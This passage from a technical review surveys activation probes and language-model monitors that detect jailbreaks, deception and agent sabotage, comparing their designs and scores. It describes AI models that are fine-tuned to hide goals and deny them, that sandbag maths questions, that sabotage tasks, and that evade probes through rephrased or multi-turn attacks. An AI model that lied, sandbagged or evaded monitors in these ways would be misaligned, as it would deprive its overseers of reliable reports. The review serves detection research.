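They also combined the probe and a language model in a cascade. The operator sets two thresholds, accepts the probe's classification when its score falls outside them, and sends the prompts in between to the language model. Referring about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Even a cascade that cost about one-fiftieth as much to run as Flash had a lower error than Flash. The language model helps most on borderline prompts, where the probe's errors differ enough from Flash's for the combination to improve on both.

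### A linear probe on every layer

Anthropic built a larger probe in a different way for its misuse filter, which targets jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) in conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) joined the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector per token and trained a linear probe on it.

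The filter has to judge a reply while the model is still writing it, but each training label describes a whole conversation. If two conversations begin with the same harmless text and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of one half throughout their shared beginning. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the linear score over the last 16 tokens, which gives $\bar z_t$, and weight the loss at each token by

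$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}.$$

A token with an averaged score of −4 then counts about one three-thousandth as much as one with a score of +4. The probe can score the shared beginning as harmless with almost no penalty, but it is penalized heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation. Each change reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most.

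In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system, the probe on all layers missed about 1.4% of attacks, and probes on fewer layers all missed more. All these probes are linear, so none could multiply stored facts together, and the improvement came from reading more layers. The extra inputs also let a linear probe fit more labellings of its training data, although neighbouring layers contain much of the same information.

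The probe outperformed a small separate language model and nearly matched one built on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. Its scores also agreed less with those of the two language models than theirs did with each other. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier therefore reduced successful attacks more than averaging the two language models did. (The researchers chose the weights of each average on the test data, which flatters all the combinations a little.)

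The final system runs the probe on all traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious exchanges to the Haiku classifier. It then judges those exchanges by a weighted sum of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. In a month-long trial, the probe escalated 5.5% of real traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. In about 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious vulnerability, and no single technique obtained detailed answers to all eight target questions. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% more computation.

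### Whether a misuse filter needs attribution

Neither company needed to know whether its probe reads a stored answer or works one out. People or language models can tell from the text whether a prompt asks for help with an attack, so they can label new examples and measure the probe's errors directly. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on labels from a separate classifier that reads text. In *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, Gerard Boxo similarly considers probes a reasonable choice for detecting jailbreaks, but thinks that deception the output doesn't reveal requires better evaluation methods.

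The argument holds for inputs like those on which the operator measured the errors, but attackers can choose different ones. The rolling-window probe missed 42.5% of attack requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, compared with 8.6% of ordinary short attacks. It also missed 26.3% of attacks that built up over several turns, even though its training data included some. Earlier probes for malicious prompts scored above 98%, but their scores fell when the phrasing changed.

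The evidence gives operators little reason to replace testing with attribution, which means finding out whether a probe reads the model's own recognition of an attack or works out the answer itself. An operator might expect a probe that reads the model's recognition to cope better with new phrasing. However, the mean-pooled linear probe missed nearly every long attack, even though it has the least capacity to work out answers itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only 20.7% of the rewritten requests when used as a classifier, a role in which it works out every answer itself. Operators learn more by measuring errors on each kind of change they expect.

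A cascade protects against some unanticipated failures, since the second classifier may catch a false alarm or settle a doubtful case. It does not protect against an attack that the probe gives a confidently low score, because neither company's cascade passes such a prompt to the second classifier.

### A training set for lies

To detect deception, Hollinsworth and colleagues enlarged the training data as well as the probe. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 families that differ in topic or format, with at most 8,000 from any one family. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

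About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets. The researchers took a conversation with an honest or deceptive answer, added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and filled in "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply. Another 18% come from models that played deception games, faced pressure to lie, or continued a conversation in which the assistant had behaved disreputably. The remaining 6% include misreported tool results and very long conversations. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain written reasoning, and few come from the models whose activations the probes read.

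The added question turns most of the dataset into the two-bit problem. Let $a$ be 1 if the first answer was deceptive, and let $b$ be 1 if the reply to the question admits deception. The reply is false if it denies a deception that happened or admits to one that didn't, so it is false exactly when $a$ and $b$ differ. If the four combinations are equally common and the last activation stores only $a$ and $b$, a linear probe on it performs at chance.

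Linear probes on single layers of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, averaged an AUROC of 0.925 on held-out FIBS transcripts. They could hardly have scored this high while guessing on three-quarters of the data. The model's own layers must have combined the first answer with the later reply in some way, a step that a linear probe can't perform. As with the model that stores the product $ab$, this doesn't establish that the model represented the reply as false.

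The researchers use the same kind of question to monitor an agent. After each action, they ask "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compute the contrast score, which is the probe's score for the reply "No." minus its score for "Yes." Anything that raises both scores equally, such as an unusual topic, cancels out. If a false reply scores higher by $k$ than a true one, the contrast is $+k$ when the agent has done something unrequested and $-k$ when it hasn't.

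Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) is a forerunner of this method. It describes linear detectors built from a generic question, "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The detectors had AUROCs above 0.99 on models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared, even though the question contained no information about the trigger or the behaviour. Anthropic attributes the result to the models' very prominent linear representation of whether they were about to misbehave.

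### Detecting sabotage by agents

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent uses tools to complete an ordinary task. In half the runs, the agent was also told to pursue a hidden side task. A language model marked the first action that served the side task. That action and every later one counted as positive, so some harmless actions have a positive label. Earlier actions and all actions in honest runs counted as negative.

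The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor that saw only the agent's actions. In BashArena, a second set of agent tasks, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. These differences are small, but the gap was wider when false positives were limited to at most 1%. At that limit, the EFC probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged a share of the positive steps that was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than the share flagged by a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. The researchers set every detector's threshold on the test data, so the rates in use will probably differ somewhat.

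The text monitors also had two disadvantages. Commercial models refused or blocked some requests to read the transcripts. When the researchers counted these refusals as alarms, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged more positive steps than any probe did in SHADE-Arena runs with Kimi K3 as the agent. More importantly, the monitors didn't see the agent's system prompt or reasoning. Probes read the agent's activations, which depend on everything in its context, including the instruction to pursue the side task. A probe couldn't succeed by detecting that instruction alone, because actions before the side task began counted as negative. But knowing what the side task is makes it much easier to recognise the first action that serves it.

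Comparing a probe directly with a text monitor also doesn't show how useful they would be together. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025), in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, propose judging a deception probe by how much it improves monitoring beyond what text alone allows. By that standard, a probe that scores slightly below a text monitor could still be worth running if it catches different cases, as the combined misuse filters did.

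### Capacity or span

On most of the larger models, the four probe designs were within 0.05 AUROC of one another in SHADE-Arena. At the 1% threshold, the linear probe even flagged the most positive steps on Nemotron-3 Ultra, the largest Nvidia model in the test. The exception was Kimi K3, where the AUROCs were:

| | Last token, layers read separately | Many tokens, layers read together |
| --- | --- | --- |
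| Linear | 0.89 | Not tested |
| Non-linear | 0.94 | 0.98 (EFC and axial) |

The number of weights doesn't explain these results. On Kimi K3, the neural-network probe on the last token has 11.0 million weights, but it did worse than both the axial probe, which has 8.1 million, and EFC, which has 5.5 million. This suggests that what a probe reads matters more than its size.

The first column gives the cleanest estimate of what capacity adds, 0.05, because only capacity changes between its two rows. Moving from the neural network to the wide-span probes adds another 0.04, but those probes also combine their inputs differently. The wide-span probes had a larger advantage in BashArena. Across three wordings of the follow-up question, they scored 0.97 to 0.99 on Kimi K3, while both last-token probes scored 0.73 to 0.85.

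Part of the gap may come from training. The researchers chose the training settings on Qwen3.5-397B and used them for every model. For the neural-network probe on Kimi K3, these settings ranked sixth of 32 and gave an AUROC of 0.917 on held-out FIBS data, below the linear probe's 0.923. The best settings would have given 0.946. For both last-token designs on Qwen3.5-397B, performance was still improving at the highest learning rate the researchers tried.

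The table has no result for a linear probe on the average activation over the same tokens and layers. Such a probe would cover the same wide span but could not compare tokens, so its score would largely explain the advantage of the EFC and axial probes. A score of 0.98 would mean that Kimi K3 stores useful information away from the last token, while a score of 0.89 would mean that the advantage comes from how the two probes combine what they read. EFC already contains such a linear branch, so the experiment would require little more than removing the covariance features and retraining.

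Larger probes show a much bigger advantage on held-out FIBS data than on agents. On Qwen3.5-397B, the axial probe had an AUROC of 0.998 and a loss one-seventh that of the average single-layer linear probe, yet the designs performed similarly in SHADE-Arena. Averaging the linear probe's six layers probably makes up some of the difference. The rest may come from patterns specific to FIBS, which a more expressive probe can fit without getting better at detecting sabotage.

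### Capacity with narrow training data

Larger probes helped less in a study that trained on far fewer lies. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared linear probes with quadratic probes, which also weigh products of pairs of inputs. Their training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of honest and deceptive replies. They tested the probes on four other kinds of lie. The table shows AUROCs at the deeper of two layers in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B.

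| Kind of lie | Linear | Quadratic | Linear, trained on the same kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convincing a user that it is, or isn't, human | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to questions on hazardous topics | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Feigned ignorance of hazardous topics | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The last column is an optimistic upper bound, since those probes were trained on other examples from the same test set and read the activation after a follow-up question. Even so, a linear probe with suitable labels can distinguish nearly all of these lies from honest replies. The probes in the first two columns were therefore limited mainly by being trained on the wrong examples, not by their capacity.

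An AUROC of 0.13 is much worse than guessing, and reversing the probe's scores would give 0.87. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents denying hazardous knowledge in the opposite way from an ordinary fabrication. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned to detect cautious or evasive wording, which could accompany honest replies in the training data but dishonest ones in this test, where the model lies by claiming ignorance.

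The comparison isn't entirely fair to quadratic probes, because Moustafa and colleagues trained on individual tokens but tested on the average activation over a reply. The score of the average equals the average of the scores for a linear probe but not for a quadratic one, so testing gives the quadratic probe a kind of input it never had in training. On Gemma-2-27B, the quadratic probe scored about 0.05 higher than the linear one on average, though both were close to chance and the researchers didn't test the differences for significance.

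Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, improved a deception probe by restricting it to part of the activation. They trained linear probes on role-playing scenarios, using one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on other kinds of deception. The probe on the full activation had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

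They then reduced each activation to its first 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. They used labels from the test domain to search for the best components, but fitted the probe's weights only on role-playing data. Sets of about 15 components raised the AUROCs to 0.929 and 0.832. The full activation already contained these directions, but the original probe had put its weight on others, apparently because those marked surface features of the role-playing scenarios.

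An operator facing a new kind of lie has no labels for such a search. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model describe each component from the transcripts that scored highest and lowest on it. The model also rated how well the contrast it described would carry over to other domains. The 19 components with the highest ratings gave AUROCs of 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging, achieving 78% and 25% of the possible improvement. The 19 components with the most variance did worse, so the benefit didn't come only from shrinking the input.

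This evidence comes from one model and one training dataset, and Yoo and Skapars didn't test whether larger probes would benefit in the same way. It fits the results from FIBS, where adding training transcripts kept improving detection in SHADE-Arena up to the full dataset. Training on many kinds of lie removes some misleading features by making them useless for fitting the labels, and choosing components removes them by hand, but extra capacity doesn't remove them in either way.

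### What the follow-up question elicits

The follow-up question makes it harder to claim that the sabotage probes detect deception as it happens, because the model may recognise the answer as false only after processing the question. The probes would then be using the model's reading comprehension rather than detecting a state present during the sabotage.

Several results from Hollinsworth and colleagues fit this explanation. Every probe did much worse on the smallest model of each family, which would also be the weakest reader. Rewording the question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 on models with 9 billion parameters or more. In the longer BashArena runs, asking specifically about a hidden side task worked better than asking whether the agent had done anything unrequested, and a reader of a long log would also find the specific question easier. Larger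 models might also represent their own deception more clearly, but that wouldn't by itself explain why the wording affects results so much on small ones.

The self-report baseline compares the probabilities that the model gives to admitting and denying when asked the same question. At the 1% threshold, the best probe on each of the three largest agents flagged more positive steps than this baseline did. This rules out one simple version of the explanation, because the activations contained information that the model's answer didn't. That information could still be a judgement the model had reached as a reader but didn't express in its answer.

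Understanding the transcript is enough to catch sabotage, since the user's request and the agent's actions usually show whether the agent did something nobody asked for. Researchers could test how much the agent's own state contributes by repackaging the transcripts as in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* and asking about "the agent" instead of "you". If a probe trained on the repackaged transcripts had the same information and did equally well, the original probe's success would not be evidence that it reads anything specific to the agent that acted.

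## Tests in which the words match and only the model differs

A probe can detect sabotage from the meaning of the text alone, so detecting it is weak evidence that the probe reads the state of the model that acted. Researchers can rule out this explanation by testing on replies that can't be classified from the visible text, such as a denial of a hidden goal that is a lie from one model and honest from another. A probe that distinguishes the two must be using something that differs between the models.

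Such tests also address a common weakness of deception probes. *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (2025) describes a probe that responded far less to ordinary replies unrelated to deception, which suggests that it partly detects text about deception, whether or not anyone is deceiving. Detecting the topic can't help a probe when the lies and the honest replies use the same words.

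### What matching the words rules out

If the lying model and the honest model produce exactly the same distribution of transcripts, every text classifier has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

Real replies differ a little. Let $\delta$ be the largest gap that any rule applied to the text can achieve between the share of lies it flags and the share of honest replies it flags. At every threshold, recall is at most the false-positive rate plus $\delta$, so

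$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{text}} \leq \int_0^1 \min(1,\, x + \delta)\, dx = \tfrac{1}{2} + \delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, no text classifier can score above 0.595. One could reach 0.995 only if $\delta$ were at least 0.9, so slight differences in wording can't explain a very high score.

A probe can exceed this limit because the two models have different weights. But the weights may differ in ways that have nothing to do with belief. Fine-tuning changes a model's activations on many kinds of text, so a probe might only detect that a model has had extra training. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, warn that behaviour implanted by researchers can be easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the method under test.

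Using several models and several goals helps. Suppose one model secretly promotes a company and another secretly assumes that its user is a woman, and both deny everything:

| | Asked about promoting the company | Asked about the user's gender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model that promotes the company | Lie | True denial |
| Model that assumes the user is a woman | True denial | Lie |

A detector could succeed within a column by recognising the model, since the question stays the same and only the model changes, or within a row by recognising the topic, since only the topic changes. It can't succeed on the whole table by recognising just one of these, because a denial is a lie only where the model and the topic match.

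The monitor could still be detecting familiarity with the topic rather than lying. Each model lies only about the one topic that its fine-tuning covered heavily, and that training may leave a trace in the activations whether or not the model believes its denial. To rule this out, researchers would need a model that had just as much training on the topic but whose denials are true.

### Answers changed by a hint, and censored answers

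Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on falsehoods that a reader can identify from the transcript, then ran three tests on introspective falsehoods, which can be labeled only with knowledge of the model. In two of the tests, the honest and deceptive answers differ in content, so a knowledgeable reader could also do well.

One test uses exam questions that the model answers consistently. The researchers added a hint that the answer key marks a particular letter as correct, and kept only replies that didn't mention the key. In the honest cases, the model gave its original answer. In the deceptive cases, it switched to the hinted letter and argued for it. The researchers then asked "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" and filled in "Yes" as the model's reply. The question is well chosen because "Yes" is false in the deceptive cases even if the answer key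 persuaded the model that its new answer was correct.

Both the axial probe and the self-report baseline had AUROCs near 1 on Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters. The researchers also applied each probe at a threshold that flags 5% of honest FIBS transcripts. On every model except Qwen3.5-2B and Nemotron-3 Nano, the axial probe flagged 53–97% of the lies and at most 7% of the honest replies. The linear and neural-network probes that read only the last token flagged at most 42% of the lies when the reasoning was hidden.

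A text monitor has a good chance of catching this too, because the transcript contains the hint and a reader who knows the subject can see the model defending a wrong answer that matches the hint.

The other test uses 90 questions that Casademunt's team wrote about topics censored in China, such as the Tiananmen protests. Chinese models often answer them falsely but sometimes correctly, which suggests that the models encode the facts. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate each answer's deceptiveness from 0 to 100. They kept only answers rated above 90 or below 10, which excluded 81–92% of each model's answers.

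All four probe designs had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The self-report baseline ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen3.5 models. The probes differed much more at the FIBS threshold. On Kimi K3, the axial and EFC probes flagged every deceptive answer and no honest one, while the neural-network probe flagged 43% of the deceptive answers and the linear probe 17%. As in SHADE-Arena, what a probe read seems to have mattered more than its size.

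The labels came from a model that saw only the question and the answer, so an informed reader could determine them from the text alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues consider an operator who can use only models that share the censorship, but even those models may be adequate monitors. When Casademunt and colleagues asked censored Qwen3 models to classify their own answers, the models did nearly as well as an uncensored one. The honest answers also came from only 2 to 22 questions per model, so a probe could have relied partly on the topic.

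### Eight models that deny a hidden goal

The remaining test comes closest to matching the words. It uses eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each with a hidden behaviour that it denies when asked. Seven come from Cooney and colleagues. Hollinsworth's team trained the eighth to recommend Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out processors.

The researchers asked each model about its own goal and about the other models' goals. They removed 153 of the 700 questions because they were too general or covered more than one goal. For example, every model would be lying if it denied having any undisclosed triggers. They kept a lie only if the model's written reasoning showed that it knew it was lying. They then deleted the reasoning and computed the probe's contrast score for the question "Did you respond truthfully?"

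In one comparison, two of the models denied having a particular goal that only one of them had. The axial probe separated their denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the true denials.

The table below compares each model's lies with its own true denials of other goals. The last two columns give the share of lies caught when at most 2% of true denials trigger an alarm.

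| Hidden behaviour | Linear AUROC | Axial AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Axial recall | Self-report recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommends Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Overpraises Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Fabricates citations on AI safety | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
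| Promotes itself over other models | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Fails maths questions in English on purpose | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

The axial probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five models, 81% and 83% on the two that assume a gender, and 63% on the one that fails at maths. Always scoring certain topics higher can't explain this pattern. A probe that always gave high scores to questions about gender would do well on the two gender models but worse on the others, because the other models answer those questions honestly. The probes also received no labels about hidden goals, so they couldn't have learned which topic each model lies about.

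The main weakness of this test is how the researchers selected the lies. The probe doesn't see the written reasoning, but every lie comes from a case where the model had written down its goal. A model that hides a goal without putting it into words might represent it differently.

The maths model may score low because the probe misses a real lie, or because the model does not believe its denial is false. Hollinsworth and colleagues favour the second explanation and suspect that the wording of the model's reasoning matters. The maths model tends to write that it is trained to underperform, whereas the gender models write that they know the user's gender.

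To test this, the researchers put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation before asking about it. The maths model first answered a maths question, usually wrongly, and then denied underperforming. The AUROC rose from 63% to 93% for this model and also rose for every other model. They conclude that the example made the model believe it had the goal.

But the example also adds evidence of the lie to the text. The transcripts with lies now contain a wrong answer followed by a denial of underperforming, while those with true denials contain an ordinary answer on another subject. A reader who can do the maths could find the contradiction without knowing anything about the model. The increase to 93% is therefore good evidence that the probe can detect the lie when the transcript contains evidence of it, but weaker evidence that it can do so in the original case, without the example.

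Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they doubt a label whenever it conflicts with the probe's output. Cooney and colleagues had found that their maths models mentioned sandbagging in their reasoning on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions, the strongest transfer of any behaviour they tested. This doesn't refute the explanation, since a model may represent its goal while doing maths but not while answering questions about itself. But researchers would need to check that without using a lie detector.

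### One model, two kinds of customer

The Bird Labs model provides a partial control for familiarity. Its system prompt includes a line identifying the user as an enterprise or free customer. The model recommended Bird Labs on 158 of 159 processor questions from enterprise customers and on none from free customers. It told both groups that it had no hidden goal, which was a lie only to enterprise customers.

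To train the student model, Hollinsworth and colleagues used a second copy of the model as a teacher. For enterprise customers, the teacher's prompt described the goal and included an instruction to deny having one. For free customers, the teacher had no such instructions. The student learned to imitate both sets of replies without seeing the instructions, so the goal had to be stored in its weights.

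At a threshold that flags 2% of honest answers, the axial probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free customers. The model has the same weights in both cases, so the probe can't just be detecting fine-tuning. The model was also trained to deny hidden goals to both groups.

The control isn't perfect. When the researchers compared the denials to free customers with the model's other honest answers, the AUROC was 0.745. All of these answers are true, so a probe that detected only lies would score about 0.5. Something other than lying, perhaps familiarity or a faint trace of the goal, raises the probe's score on questions about Bird Labs, though not enough to trigger many alarms. Training was also less disruptive for free customers because the teacher there behaved like the original model, so the enterprise training may have left a stronger trace, apart from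 any effect of belief.

Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the model as having two personas, one of which "believes" that it has no hidden goal. Low scores may therefore reflect only the active persona. An auditor who questioned this model as a free customer would hear true denials and see almost no alarms, even though the model deceives its enterprise customers.

### What the self-report baseline implies

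The axial probe's median AUROC over the eight models is 90.8%. The self-report baseline, which has no trained weights, has a median of 91.3%. After the question "Did you respond truthfully?", its score is

$$\log p(\text{No}) - \log p(\text{Yes}) = (\lambda_{\text{No}} - \lambda_{\text{Yes}})^\top h,$$

where $h$ is the final activation (after rescaling) and $\lambda_w$ is the row of the model's output matrix that scores the word $w$. The normalising terms of the two probabilities cancel. Self-report is thus a linear probe on the last layer, with a direction that the model already uses to choose its words.

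This result is useful for attribution because the detector is untrained and so can't have worked out the answer itself. When self-report separates a model's lies from its true denials, the model has made the distinction, at least by the time it has processed the question. It can't have done so just by understanding the transcript, which doesn't reveal the model's goal.

Expressive probes add little on these models. The linear, neural-network and EFC probes have medians of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90, all within about 0.02 of the axial probe's. Median recall at 2% false positives is also about the same for the axial probe (40%) and self-report (39%). But self-report is clearly better than the axial probe on the two gender models. The probes read layers up to 90% of the way through the model, so either they missed a signal in those layers or the signal becomes clear only near the output.

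The detectors differ more on individual models than their medians suggest. On the model that overpraises Anthropic researchers, the axial probe catches 42% of the lies and self-report catches 7%. On the self-promoting model, the axial probe catches 17% and self-report catches 43%. Running both might catch more lies than running either alone.

Self-report is vulnerable to training that rewards a model for standing by its lies, because such training acts directly on the probabilities that the baseline reads. A probe on earlier layers could still work after such training if the training changed only how the model answers. The eight models had learned to deny their goals, but evidently the denial didn't fully carry over to the follow-up question.

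### Trained liars in "Did you lie?"

In "Did you lie?", which the UK AI Security Institute published in June 2026, Cooney and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about probes. They first asked whether models trained to lie really do so, since a lie detector would be right not to flag a model that only repeats a trained sentence. They surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs that lying would require.

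They therefore trained 13 models of their own, covering seven hidden behaviours on two closely related versions of Qwen. For each behaviour, they wrote a system prompt describing it, collected replies to about 2,000 questions, and discarded the replies whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They then fine-tuned the model on the remaining replies without the system prompt.

This training also teaches the model what to write in its reasoning, so the reasoning alone is weak evidence of belief. The researchers tested some of the models on unfamiliar tasks where the belief matters but nobody asks about it, such as translating a sentence whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models acted on their trained belief in 60% of cases with the older version of Qwen and 78% with the newer one. An earlier model from other researchers, trained to assume a female user, still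 assumed a male one 23% of the time.

Cooney and colleagues compared lies from these models with lies that prompts induced in ordinary models. For the prompted lies, they tested 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters on trivia questions that each model could answer correctly. One detector is a probe trained on true and false statements. Another, Did-You-Lie, reads the activation at a model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie in the last message?" A third uses the model's probabilities on 50 unrelated questions.

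Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5. The table gives medians, and its prompted results come from the models the trained liars are based on.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
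| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the thresholds, which the researchers set so that each flags 1% of replies to ordinary requests. A detector that then flags 5% of the lies and 1% of the honest replies has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, even if it ranks lies above honest replies fairly well. The statement probe's AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models suggests that something like this happened.

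The researchers also put the original instructions back into the system prompt of an ordinary model, so that it behaved like the gender models without any fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe worked well there, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85. Cooney and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning caused the probe's decline. But the prompt also contains the secret in words, so the probe could have relied on the model detecting that its reply contradicted its instructions. The fine-tuned models have the secret only in their weights, so their text contains no such contradiction.

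A language model that read each transcript, including the written reasoning, did best on the trained liars, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly an artefact. They had selected training replies whose reasoning revealed the belief, which is what this judge looks for. Its score doesn't show how well it would detect a liar that leaves its belief out of its reasoning.

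### Why the two studies differ

Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven of these same models and found much better detection. In their appendix, the median AUROC on similar questions is 0.94 for the axial probe and 0.75 for Did-You-Lie.

For this comparison, the axial probe's input was the transcript with the written reasoning included. The goal appears in that reasoning, so the denial contradicts something in the text, and the probe was trained to detect that kind of falsehood. With the reasoning removed and the follow-up question added, its median on the seven models is 0.90. Including the reasoning helped most on the two gender models, where the probe averaged 0.95 with it and 0.82 without it.

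The probe's design explains some of the remaining difference. Linear probes on single layers, trained on the same FIBS data, had medians between 0.74 and 0.86 at the four deeper layers. From this, the researchers calculate that the axial design accounts for at least 0.09 of the gap. But the axial probe has more capacity and also reads more layers and tokens. When the researchers averaged linear probes over six layers and used the follow-up question, the median over all eight models was within 0.01 of the axial probe's. Averaging layers may therefore provide most of the gain that seemed to come from a larger probe.

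The rest, at most about 0.11, comes from other differences that the researchers didn't separate. Did-You-Lie was trained on one narrow kind of lie, about which country a famous city is in, while FIBS is far more varied. The studies also used different questions and honest cases, and Cooney and colleagues' average included an older base model. A follow-up question isn't enough by itself. Moustafa and colleagues tested six probe designs on a Mistral model that hides its user's gender, and the one with a follow-up question had AUROCs of only 0.43 and 0.29 at the two layers they tried.

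The studies also emphasise different measures. If a probe catches 40% of lies and raises false alarms on 2% of honest replies, as the axial probe typically did, its balanced accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.40 + 0.98) = 0.69.$$

Did-You-Lie's figure is 0.65. The axial probe had an advantage because its thresholds were set on the test data, so the two probes may be closer at a strict threshold than their AUROCs suggest. Neither probe comes close to supporting confident claims about what a model believes.

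### What activations add to a text monitor

For an operator who already runs a text monitor, the relevant measure is the black-to-white gain of Parrack and colleagues:

$$\text{gain} = \text{AUROC}(\text{text and activations}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{text}).$$

How much activations can improve on a text monitor depends heavily on the test. When the words match exactly, the text monitor scores 0.5, so activations can raise the score by at most 0.5. They can add little when the text alone is enough to decide most cases.

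EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* reports results from a lie-detection contest in July 2026. The team's text monitor, a 9-billion-parameter model, first answered each question from its own knowledge, without seeing the suspect model's reply. It then listed the factual claims in that reply and judged whether the reply was deceptive. Its mean AUROC over three model families and two datasets was 0.926.

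For the contest's other track, the team added two signals from the suspect model. One was the probability it gave to "no" when asked whether its own reply had been accurate and honest. The other was a linear probe, which the system used only when the transcript contained tool calls and the monitor found no factual claims to check. Together they raised the AUROC by 0.019 to 0.945, about a quarter of the distance to a perfect score. But on one of the six combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC fell from 0.923 to 0.905.

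These figures don't separate the probe's contribution from that of the self-evaluation. The self-evaluation applied to every transcript and needs only output probabilities, so much of the gain may have come from asking the model. EleutherAI reports that all five linear probes it tested ranked lies below honest replies on at least one unfamiliar dataset, which is a reason to use a probe selectively.

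Many of the contest's lies were false factual claims that a well-informed reader could check, so the small gain doesn't predict how much activations would help with hidden goals. The eight models of Hollinsworth and colleagues would be a better test. Researchers could pool all their denials, give the text monitor the transcripts without the reasoning or model names, then add self-report, and then a probe. Any improvement from adding the probe would show how much the activations reveal beyond the model's own answer.

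## When the monitor is itself a language model

Every detector described so far outputs a number. A language model can also take activations as input and write about them in English, so an operator can ask it a new question without training a new probe. Such a reader is among the highest-capacity monitors. The neural-network probe on Kimi K3 has 11 million weights, while a reader built from Llama-3.3-70B has 70 billion and has learned a great deal about how tests, lies and conversations usually go. It can compare any two facts it finds in an activation, but it can also report facts that the activation doesn't contain.

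### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions about the activations of a target model. Each oracle starts as a copy of its target. To query it, a researcher runs the target on some text and records activations $v_1, \ldots, v_K$ at one layer. The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, $K$ placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. After the oracle's second layer, the researcher adds each recorded vector to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

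$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \, \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

The rescaling gives each vector the same length as the activation it is added to, so the oracle can read different layers without further adjustment. The oracle then writes its answer as usual.

The training data contain about a million examples of three kinds:

- The target has a system prompt, for instance to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about that prompt. Some of the activations come from later parts of the conversation.
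- The oracle answers yes-or-no questions adapted from seven classification datasets.
- The oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that come just before or after the ones whose activations it received. This task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles only on activations from ordinary models, then tested them on models that had learned to hide something. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word was not in the prompt, and the oracle was not trained on these models, so it must have got the word from the activations. This is good evidence that a reader this large can detect something specific to the target model.

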